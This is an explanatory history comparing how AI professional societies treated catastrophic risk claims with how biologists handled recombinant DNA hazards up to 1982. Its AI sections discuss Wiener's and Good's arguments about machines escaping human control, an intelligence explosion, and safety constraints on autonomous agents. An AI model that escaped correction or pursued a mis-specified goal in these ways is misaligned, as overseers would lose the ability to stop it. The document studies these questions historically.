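# How professional AI research societies handled catastrophic risk claims before and after 2015

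## What the professional societies can do, and the early warnings about intelligent machines

Three professional societies represent and publish much of the world's research on artificial intelligence (AI): the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). These membership bodies of researchers and engineers run conferences and journals, and may issue codes, standards and policy statements. For decades, people inside and outside the societies have made catastrophic risk claims about AI, meaning claims that it could kill very large numbers of people or permanently end human control of the future.

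New warnings from within the AI industry revived the argument in September 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026). For comparison, molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments in the 1970s and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to settle the terms for resuming them. AI researchers had heard their first serious warnings well before that meeting, before AAAI existed or the IEEE took its present form.

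### The three societies and their powers

The ACM is the oldest of the three under its present name. Computing pioneers founded it in 1947, and it now has roughly 100,000 members from every branch of computing. It has a special interest group for those who work on AI. Members elect its president, who sits on a governing Council.

The IEEE was formed in 1963, when a society of electrical engineers founded in 1884 merged with a society of radio engineers founded in 1912. It has more than 450,000 members, in power engineering and telecommunications as well as computing, so AI researchers are a small minority. The members elect a president, who heads the governing Board of Directors.

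AAAI is the only one of the three devoted to AI. It was founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2007. It has a few thousand members, far fewer than the other two, and they elect a president and an executive council. The president is therefore likely to be a well-known AI researcher, whereas an IEEE president may never have worked on AI.

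The societies can respond to a claim about risk in similar ways. AAAI's website lists a main conference, several specialised ones (including one on AI, ethics and society that it runs with the ACM), a magazine, two presidential panels and two old policy reports. The ACM and the IEEE publish far more, and both have committees that write policy statements. Of the three, only the IEEE is a major writer of technical standards.

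| Means | Who decides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Conference programmes | Programme chairs and reviewers | Nobody, though authors must obey the submission rules |
| Journals and magazines | Editors and reviewers | Nobody, with the same exception |
| Presidential panels (AAAI) | The president, who commissions them | Nobody |
| Codes of ethics | The governing body | Members, who can lose their membership |
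| Technical standards (IEEE) | Working groups, a ballot and a standards board | Nobody, until a law, contract or buyer demands compliance |
| Policy statements | Policy committees or the governing body | Nobody |

Only the codes of ethics bind anyone directly, and only weakly. A doctor who loses a licence must stop practising, but an AI researcher whom the ACM expels can keep working, because nobody needs a society's permission to train a model. The societies' main leverage is over publication. A paper at a leading conference can make a career in computer science, so a rule about what authors must disclose, or may not submit, would reach many people who never joined a society.

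### Official positions, publications and personal opinions

An official position is a statement that a society's governing body has adopted. Most of what appears under a society's name is not an official position. A conference paper presents its authors' views, and reviewers who accept it vouch for its interest and competence without agreeing to its conclusions. A presidential panel's report usually isn't an official position either, unless the governing body adopts it. Officers also speak for themselves, even if their office gives their opinions more weight. In 2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, was giving his own opinion when he told the *New York Times* that computer scientists must respond to the idea of superintelligent machines, in remarks quoted in the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009).

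Mistaking individual papers for the position of a society or the whole field can produce contradictory histories. At AAAI's 1994 conference, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni issued a "call to arms" in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), arguing that researchers needed a credible way to make autonomous agents safe before releasing them into the world. Thirty-two years earlier, Arthur Samuel of IBM, one of the best-known AI researchers of the day, had declared AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962). A historian who took the 1994 paper as AAAI's view would conclude that the profession was demanding safety guarantees two decades before 2015, while one who took Samuel's view as the field's would conclude that it had dismissed the danger from the start. Neither text was an official position. Weld and Etzioni were computer scientists at the University of Washington,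 and Samuel's article appeared in a journal of political and social science.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

The worry about machines that outthink people is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a warning Alan Turing gave in 1951. Turing thought that even if people could keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species ...".

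Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made an argument for the worry in a December 1959 lecture at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association's journal *Science* printed it the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by rejecting the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in. Its counterexample is IBM's checkers programs, which score each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move. A learning version also reviews past games and shifts the weights towards those that won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

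Wiener then turned to speed, granting that people may always be able to work out eventually why a machine acted as it did, but warning that this can take longer than the action itself. An off switch helps only an operator who knows when to use it, and with a fast machine people may not know "until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because no signal tells him where his legs are.

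Wiener's last step concerned goals. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener thought machines would follow goals just as literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, since enough real experience would probably have wiped out humanity already. If the games were scored slightly wrong, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people who cannot intervene once a machine has started need to be certain that the goal they have given it is the one they want, and not "a colorful imitation" of it.

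Wiener asked little of his colleagues. He ended the article by appealing for people to imagine where new powers may lead, and he doubted that rushing to use them is always best. He did not propose halting any research or give professional societies anything to do.

Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* quotes him as writing, "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic." He argued that a machine has no will and that, barring an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer wrote. He claimed that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

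Samuel's genie passage is a good reply to someone who fears that machines will come to resent their owners. It is much weaker against Wiener, whose examples don't require a machine to have a will. The bottle factory has none, and its owner still goes bankrupt. Wiener in fact located the trouble in what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions": the programmer chooses the goal, the machine derives the steps, and the programmer would have forbidden some of those steps if asked. The two men disagreed openly about whether machines can be original, but the genie passage does not settle the separate question of whether a machine without a will can still do great harm.

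Samuel's own program later became evidence against his view of originality. In the survey *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973), who headed a leading British AI group, credited the program with helping to discredit the cruder forms of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in".

Wiener had met resistance from colleagues long before this exchange. When he warned of wholly automatic factories run by artificial brains, Time reported that many of them admitted he was a great mathematician but accused him of sensationalism. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page whose headline has "IBM experts" ruling out any takeover by electronic brains, identifying the speaker only by employer. Samuel had not softened two decades later. Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier, more optimistic papers, Samuel (1981), in *The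 Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified. Computers' two further decades of useful service were fair evidence about the computers of 1981, but Wiener had been writing about machines that would work "at a higher and higher psychological level", and those had not arrived. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) later praised Wiener for treating it as a scientist's duty to speak out, but it, too, did not represent an IEEE position.

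### Good's intelligence explosion

Wiener did not claim that machines would outstrip human intelligence across the board. He expected the brain to stay ahead at some level "for a long time at least". The British statistician I. J. Good, who had been a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, supplied the missing claim. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes up a few lines:

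1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. After the first ultraintelligent machine, people would therefore never have to invent anything again, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

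The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth, which Good called unquestionable, does not. Suppose improvements get harder to find, so that each generation of machines adds half as much ability as the one before. If the first redesign adds 10 points, the next adds 5 and the next 2.5, and the total gain never passes 20. Whether ability explodes or levels off depends on how fast the returns shrink, an empirical question on which Good offered no evidence.

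The argument needs another premise to get to the first such machine. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good guessed in reply that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence could, it was "fairly probable", build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

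Good was not calling for restraint either. His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Citing an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, he suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that the human race might become redundant and that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value might be negative. He gave no further argument for the control condition in the fifth step, and it tends to be left out when he is quoted. The collection of his sayings at organism.earth, for example, ends the sentence just before it. The same collection includes his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but that does not show that his reasoning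 about what would follow from such a machine was wrong.

Later writers named the stages of this story. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as humans across most intellectual tasks, which is roughly the machine that Bowden saw no point in building. *Superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, which Good called an ultraintelligent machine. The *intelligence explosion* is the hypothesised runaway process in which AI systems design ever more capable AI systems. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The catastrophic risk claim more or less consists of Good's reason to expect machines of overwhelming ability and Wiener's reason to doubt that they will do what their makers meant.

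### What AI conferences and journals published before 2008

The IEEE, one of the three societies, was present almost from the start. According to a footnote, Good's paper came partly from a talk in the artificial intelligence sessions of the IEEE's winter meetings in January 1963, the month the IEEE was formed. It is unclear whether the talk covered the intelligence explosion. Good recalled that a speaker at the meetings had made an objection much like Bowden's, about cost rather than danger, so engineers there were at least discussing whether human-level machines would be worth having.

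For the rest of the decade, the argument about machines escaping control went on mostly outside engineering. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), a historian's account, treats Wiener's essay as the symbolic start of a new way of thinking about people and machines. Social critics such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul took up the theme, and it appeared in the films *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. The public's main fear was that a technical fault would set off nuclear weapons. Good had remarked that people seldom raised the intelligence explosion outside science fiction.

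That was still close to true thirty years later. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge brought Good's idea to a new audience with *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which predicted the imminent creation of entities more intelligent than humans. He presented it at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, then published it in the *Whole Earth Review*, a counterculture magazine. None of the three societies was involved in the symposium or the publication.

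The work the societies did publish on the subject in those years started from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which robots have three built-in laws. The first law forbids them to harm a human being or to let one come to harm. The IEEE's magazine *Computer* published *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), a two-part article on what the laws imply for information technology. A few months later, Weld and Etzioni presented a paper at AAAI that was the most technical treatment of the three-law idea from the period.

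Weld and Etzioni give everyday examples. A robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves the steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent, told to bring disk use below 90 per cent, does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. These are small-scale versions of Wiener's monkey's paw, and Weld and Etzioni tried to prevent them through programming. They worked with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal, and gave the planner two new kinds of instruction.

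The first, *dont-disturb*, names a condition that the agent must never break. If W₀ describes the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the agent's j-th action, a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) when every instance of C that is true in W₀ remains true in every Wⱼ. The agent is responsible only for new damage, so a private file that was already open to everyone when it started is not its concern. A set of these rules can never contradict itself, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. The second instruction, *restore*, is weaker and requires only that the condition hold again when the plan ends. Dont-disturb takes strict priority over the user's orders, which in turn take strict priority over restore.

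When the planner considers an action that would break a dont-disturb rule, it can respond in four ways. It can show that the supposed damage already existed at the start, prevent the circumstances in which the action does damage, take a further step so that the result no longer counts as damage, or drop the action. Only the last two are available in the disk example, where the agent must either copy the file to tape before deleting it or find another way to free the space.

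The method assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the world, that nothing changes except through its own actions, and that every action has a predictable result. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that no real setting meets these assumptions, and called relaxing them the most important open problem. Somebody must also think of each rule in advance, which is the difficulty Wiener had raised. Weld and Etzioni gave a practical motive for their work, which was that society would reject autonomous agents that nobody could make safe. They wrote nothing about superintelligence or the end of human control, and remarked that the robot brain of Asimov's stories was "not yet within our grasp".

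The paper found readers but did not start a movement. Seven years later, at a workshop on intelligent agents, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) offered "a response to the call to arms" in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*. Milind Tambe and Etzioni both sat on AAAI's panel on long-term AI futures in 2008 and 2009. The ACM's contribution had more to do with ordinary engineering than with catastrophic risk. Weld and Etzioni cited Nancy Leveson's 1986 survey of software safety in *ACM Computing Surveys*, and the ACM's RISKS Forum had been collecting reports of computer failures since 1985. AAAI's website has two past policy reports, from 1994 and 1995, and neither mentions a hazard in its title. One was addressed to the Pentagon's research agency, and the other was about the national information infrastructure.

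The period opens with a rebuttal by one eminent researcher in another association's journal, followed by scattered interest in a smaller, similar problem. Only a systematic search of several decades of proceedings and magazines could show that the societies were silent about catastrophic risk, and a handful of well-known papers is no substitute. Among these papers, those in the societies' own venues were about agents that delete files, while those about the fate of humanity appeared elsewhere.

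### The dismissal-to-engagement account

According to the common account, AI researchers and their societies dismissed catastrophic risk claims as science fiction until about 2015. In this account, leading figures then accepted within a year or two that the claims deserved serious work, and the societies followed.

The claim combines several assertions, each of which could be true without the others. One is about timing. Another is about who changed position, because a few presidents changing their minds is different from a governing body voting. The hardest to pin down is about which risks they engaged with. A society can do a great deal about near-term risks (harms from AI systems already in use or soon to be, such as software faults, bias, misuse and job loss) and appear engaged without addressing the catastrophic claim. Weld and Etzioni's paper shows how easily the two kinds of risk can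 be confused, since it can be read as early work on controlling a superintelligence or as a sensible precaution against losing one's files.

"Dismissal" describes Samuel well enough, but not AAAI in 1994, which had published a call for safe agents and taken no position on any larger risk. Dating the change to 2015 is also questionable, because AAAI's president commissioned a panel in 2008 to consider, among other things, "the potential for loss of human control of computer-based intelligences".

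## How molecular biologists dealt with recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1982

In the summer of 1971, molecular biologists faced a catastrophic risk claim about their own work on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The fear was that a bacterium carrying the wrong piece of DNA could spread cancer or an untreatable infection outside the laboratory. The biologists took three years to get from one researcher's objection to a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to some of the research. Government rules followed almost two years later.

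### The objection to Berg's experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells and see whether the genes worked there. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, planned to do the reverse and put the virus's genes into bacteria. As Yi (2025) explains in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Mertz would join SV40's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another, and put the combined ring into *Escherichia coli*. The bacteria would copy the virus's genes as they multiplied, and she could use the copies to study how the virus causes tumours.

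SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. When Mertz described her plan to combine them at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed, and he telephoned Berg on 28 June 1971 to object. The fullest account of what followed is Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981. He quotes Pollack as later calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", because it would be a disaster if one of the viruses in laboratories turned out to cause cancer in people.

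Berg dismissed the objection at first, then spent the summer discussing it with colleagues. At a summer school in Sicily, about 80 people argued over it until midnight. Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards, while the students wanted to discuss whether anyone should engineer genes at all, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025). Mertz had similar doubts and told Berg that she would drop the project. In the autumn, Berg shelved the bacterial half of the plan but continued with the other half, which contributed to his Nobel Prize in 1980.

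Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, meanwhile tried a more modest form of control. He wanted to send samples of his hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus only to laboratories that acknowledged the possible hazards and agreed to take precautions. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure and the new director of Cold Spring Harbor, listed the ways he could force Lewis to hand over the viruses. The NIH eventually adopted Lewis's condition, but Fredrickson adds that some researchers who signed the agreement did not keep it.

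Berg also asked Pollack to help him organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists, nearly all American, attended it in January 1973 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where AAAI's panel on long-term AI futures would later meet. They looked for evidence that laboratory viruses cause cancer in people and found none. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, with no visible effect on cancer rates. One speaker, Francis Black of Yale, suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for controlling cancer. Watson replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research. Lewis left the meeting less worried than before. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

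### The Gordon Conference letter and the moratorium

The question came up again within months because of a new enzyme. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found that the enzyme, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA. These ends attach to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme, so joining DNA, which had been laborious, became fairly easy. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford soon used EcoRI to join two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into *E. coli*.

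Boyer described this work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal gathering of specialists in New Hampshire. Somebody called out that scientists could now combine any DNA. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards, which the chairs scheduled for half an hour on the last morning. Those still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and to publish their request. Singer and Söll published it as a letter in *Science* that September, warning that hybrid molecules "of unpredictable nature" might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public.

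The National Academy, unlike AAAI or the ACM, is a body whose existing members elect new ones and whose main jobs include advising the US government. Its president, Philip Handler, gave the matter to the academy's new Assembly of Life Sciences, which asked Singer who should lead the study. She suggested Berg, who brought six colleagues together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. Berg later recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

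Handler was determined that the group's report should not look like a private letter between scientists, so the group became a formal academy committee. The academy's reviewers also helped turn the report from a text about the signatories' own self-sacrifice into an appeal to scientists everywhere. Berg at first refused Cohen a place, but invited him and Boyer to sign after Cohen threatened to write his own letter. The eleven signatories therefore included the two men whose experiments had prompted the alarm and who had much to lose from a halt.

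In the letter, which *Science* printed on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have.
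- **Type 2:** joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself. Mertz's abandoned experiment belonged here.

In their 1974 letter "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules," Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked other scientists to weigh carefully any plan to put animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the director of the NIH to set up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would be postponed or possibly abandoned.

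The moratorium was narrower than the word suggests. In the DNA Learning Center interview *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg objects to the term because "we didn't ask for any cessation of the experiments". The letter asked only that scientists not *start* experiments of the two types. Some scientists went further. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, pledged to stop type 1 experiments he already had under way and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum on the dangers of *E. coli*.

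The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as "universally observed". The signatories had not set up any way to check compliance, so this presumably means that no breach became known. Governments abroad helped. The French research agency applied the same halt when it reviewed grants that summer, and Britain appointed a working party under Eric Ashby, a former Cambridge vice-chancellor, within days. Not everyone in Europe trusted the Americans' motives. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, quote the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann's report of a colleague who suspected a "closed shop", in which the Americans would keep exploring their early results while telling everyone else to wait.

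### The Asilomar meeting of February 1975

The international meeting opened at Asilomar on 24 February 1975 and lasted three and a half days. Berg drew up the final list of about 150 scientists, about 90 from the United States and the rest from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist and one of the organisers, reminded the participants at the start that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

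For two days the participants seemed unlikely to agree. A working group on plasmids proposed a long and strict classification of experiments. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, feared that its recommendations would become legislation. Watson, who had signed the letter of 1974, now wanted to end the moratorium without any such restrictions, and Singer jumped up to ask him what had changed in six months. The working group on animal viruses, by contrast, wrote a single page concluding that the National Cancer Institute's existing precautions were enough for nearly everything. Lewis was the only member to dissent, and he attached a page explaining his disagreement.

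Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked for a show of hands from members of the plasmid group who had handled organisms capable of causing one. The members admitted that they had too little experience. Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". The jibe was partly fair, because whether an altered *E. coli* could spread was a question about infectious disease, and most of the people in the room were specialists in genes. Anderson and another British scientist had brought evidence that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that laboratories normally used, was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the participants never found time to think it through.

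Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, did the most to find a solution. He asked whether anyone believed the work carried no hazard, then led a session on making the organisms themselves safe by crippling them so that they could not live outside the laboratory. Specialists in viruses that infect bacteria stayed up that night and had a design on paper by morning.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence, strict liability and the possibility that the secretary of labor would gain authority over their experiments. Fredrickson reports that this made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote through the night, and on the last morning Brenner forced a vote on a single sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. Minutes before the noon deadline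 Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement, although Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and Lederberg.

The next day the NIH's new advisory committee held its first meeting and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### Matching containment to risk

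The scientists at Asilomar could not measure the risks, and the experiments that might have measured them were often the ones they had stopped. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) therefore proposed two principles in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Researchers should make containment part of the design of every experiment, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. *Containment* means using physical barriers, or organisms weakened so that they cannot survive outside the laboratory, to keep an experiment from doing harm. According to *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material*, Brenner had earlier recommended graded categories of risk to Ashby's working party in Britain.

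The arrangement let people who disagreed about how dangerous recombinant DNA was still agree on what to do about it. They only had to decide which of four levels each experiment belonged in, and they could move an experiment up or down as they learned more.

| Level | Kind of experiment | Physical containment | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards well understood and expected to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
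| Low | New kinds of organism, but no sign that they will spread, sicken or resist treatment more than before | As above, with no pipetting by mouth, restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that makes a spray | Existing strains until safer ones are ready |
| Moderate | A significant potential to cause disease or disrupt ecosystems | As above, with gloves, filters on vacuum lines, and air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Strains with a clearly reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
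| High | Potentially severe disease or disruption | Air locks, showers and changes of clothing, treatment of all waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested strains whose growth can be confined to the laboratory |

Some experiments were to be postponed because no existing containment was good enough. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying the genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria able to make something harmful.

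Mertz's experiment shows how the scheme worked. Its DNA comes from an animal virus, its carrier is a bacterial plasmid and its host is *E. coli*. For this combination, the statement requires a moderate-risk laboratory and a carrier and host shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. Such strains were still being developed in February 1975, so she would have had to wait. The requirements would have been lighter if she had isolated and purified one piece of the virus's DNA and shown that it did not turn cells cancerous. She could then have used an ordinary plasmid in a moderate-risk laboratory straight away, or worked in a low-risk laboratory once the safer strains were available.

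In 1976 the NIH replaced the interim rules with its own guidelines, which kept this structure and separated physical from biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one with air locks. Biological containment had three grades for *E. coli*. EK1 was the standard K-12 strain, EK2 was a weakened strain of which no more than one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 was a weakened strain that tests in animals had also confirmed to be safe.

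Even a survival rate of one in 100 million matters when the numbers are large. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so spilling all of it could leave about 10,000 survivors, and spilling 100 litres could leave about a million. This is one reason to treat large-scale work separately and to combine weakened organisms with strong physical containment.

Laboratories continued to match containment to risk after the alarm over recombinant DNA faded. Beeckman and Rüdelsheim (2020), in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, found this approach in many of the reference documents that laboratories around the world now use, often with four risk groups and stricter containment for higher risks.

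### What the NIH could enforce

The NIH committee spent the rest of 1975 writing the permanent guidelines. Forty-nine biologists at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop signed a letter accusing the committee of diluting the Asilomar standards in its July draft, and the committee adopted a stricter version in December (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Singer described the guidelines as the result of a year and a half of intensive work. Fredrickson issued them on 23 June 1976.

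The committee could only advise. The power of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) came from its money, since a university that ignored the guidelines risked losing its grants. The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) describes the guidelines as governing research that the NIH supports, which left out private companies. From 1980 the NIH ran a scheme under which companies could agree to comply, and Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) write in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that companies did so voluntarily.

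Researchers at UCSF broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene, so control over funding did not guarantee compliance either. Yi takes this as a sign that commercial competition was overtaking the system. It was an early case, and other breaches may have gone unnoticed. Still, the NIH had much more power over academic biologists than a professional society has through its code of ethics, because most of these biologists could not work without grants.

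### Cambridge, Congress and the membership societies

Unlike the NIH, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, could make law for everyone within its boundaries. In the spring of 1976, Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA work became known. Two Harvard scientists, the biologist Ruth Hubbard and her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald, took their objections to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who was already quarrelling with the university over its tax privileges. The city council held its first public hearing on 23 June, the day the NIH guidelines came out. After a second hearing on 7 July, it imposed a six-month halt and created a review board of citizens.

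The board questioned experts on both sides for five months. In January 1977 it recommended letting the laboratory go ahead, and in February the city adopted the first recombinant DNA law in the United States. The ordinance mostly repeated the NIH guidelines but added some precautions and a local committee to check that laboratories complied. Leber's account of the dispute, *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (2025), points out that Harvard never used the new laboratory for P3 work. By the time it was finished, the NIH had relaxed its rules and the work could be done in an ordinary laboratory.

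Historians have often treated Cambridge as a model of public participation in science. Leber thinks they have made too much of it, partly because nearby MIT held a large collection of interviews and recordings about the episode, and partly because one of its main historians, Sheldon Krimsky, had sat on the review board. The outcome supports Leber's more modest reading, since the citizens ended up largely agreeing with the NIH's existing position. But they extended the rules to people outside the NIH's authority without driving the research away. When the biotechnology company Biogen opened in Cambridge in 1983, Vellucci said he had no worries about the research as long as the company paid its taxes. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that local regulation in Greater Boston made the modern biotechnology industry possible there.

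Congress could have set rules for the whole country. It debated more than a dozen bills between 1976 and 1978 but passed none. Scientists lobbied hard against the stricter ones. Participants at the 1977 Gordon Conference signed a resolution against restrictive legislation, four years after participants at the 1973 conference had raised the alarm. That September the policy committee of the American Society for Microbiology adopted nine principles that it thought should guide any law.

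The society is the closest counterpart in this history to AAAI, the ACM or the IEEE. It first appears in Peterson's chronology at this point, six years after Pollack's telephone call, when the subject was how the government should regulate the research rather than whether scientists should stop it. Individuals, a conference, an academy and a funding agency had taken the earlier steps. Biologists did not need a membership society to start a moratorium, though one proved useful when the argument moved to Congress.

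### EMBO and the relaxation of the rules

The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) was not that kind of membership society either. Cassata and de Chadarevian describe it as a club of self-appointed elite scientists, founded in 1964, that administered money from Western European governments. It co-sponsored the 1975 meeting and helped pay for Europeans to attend. Its own advisory committee on recombinant DNA first met in February 1976 and proposed that Western Europe adopt the forthcoming NIH guidelines.

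The committee had no regulatory authority, but it used its influence mainly to loosen the rules. It regarded the American guidelines as the upper limit of what was necessary. Weissmann told the NIH that any further tightening would be unwarranted, and the journalist Nicholas Wade wrote that the Europeans had acquired a kind of "veto power" over the American draft. Britain's national board instead judged experiments case by case, and included representatives of laboratory employees and the public as well as scientists.

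The differences between countries then became an argument for relaxing the rules. In late 1977 the French authorities approved an experiment with DNA from an adenovirus, a common cause of respiratory infections, in a P3 laboratory. The American guidelines required a P4 laboratory for the same work, and very few existed. John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, argued for change at an NIH hearing that December, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that Americans could not. In January 1978 virologists at a joint NIH-EMBO workshop in Ascot, England, concluded that copying a virus's DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so. The revised guidelines of December 1978 adopted their recommendations with few changes and moved the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions.

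Evidence played a part in this. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists had dismissed the idea that K-12 could easily become a dangerous gut microbe. EMBO also ran the kind of experiment that the 1974 letter had asked for. Its researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into recombinant molecules and tested whether these could infect mouse cells. All were less infective than the virus's own DNA, most of them much less. But EMBO's committee received those results only in 1980, after the main relaxation of the rules. In 1978 the NIH was relying mostly on expert judgement, and foreign competition was adding pressure. A resident of Frederick, Maryland, had gone to court to stop a planned American experiment with the same virus until the NIH had assessed its environmental impact, but the court let it go ahead in late 1978.

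In January 1980 the NIH lowered the containment required for most recombinant DNA experiments to P1. In September 1981 its advisory committee, by then one-third non-scientists, recommended turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. The NIH's 1982 revision simplified the rules again but kept them compulsory for the institutions it funded, as they still are.

### The criticisms, and what the participants say in reply

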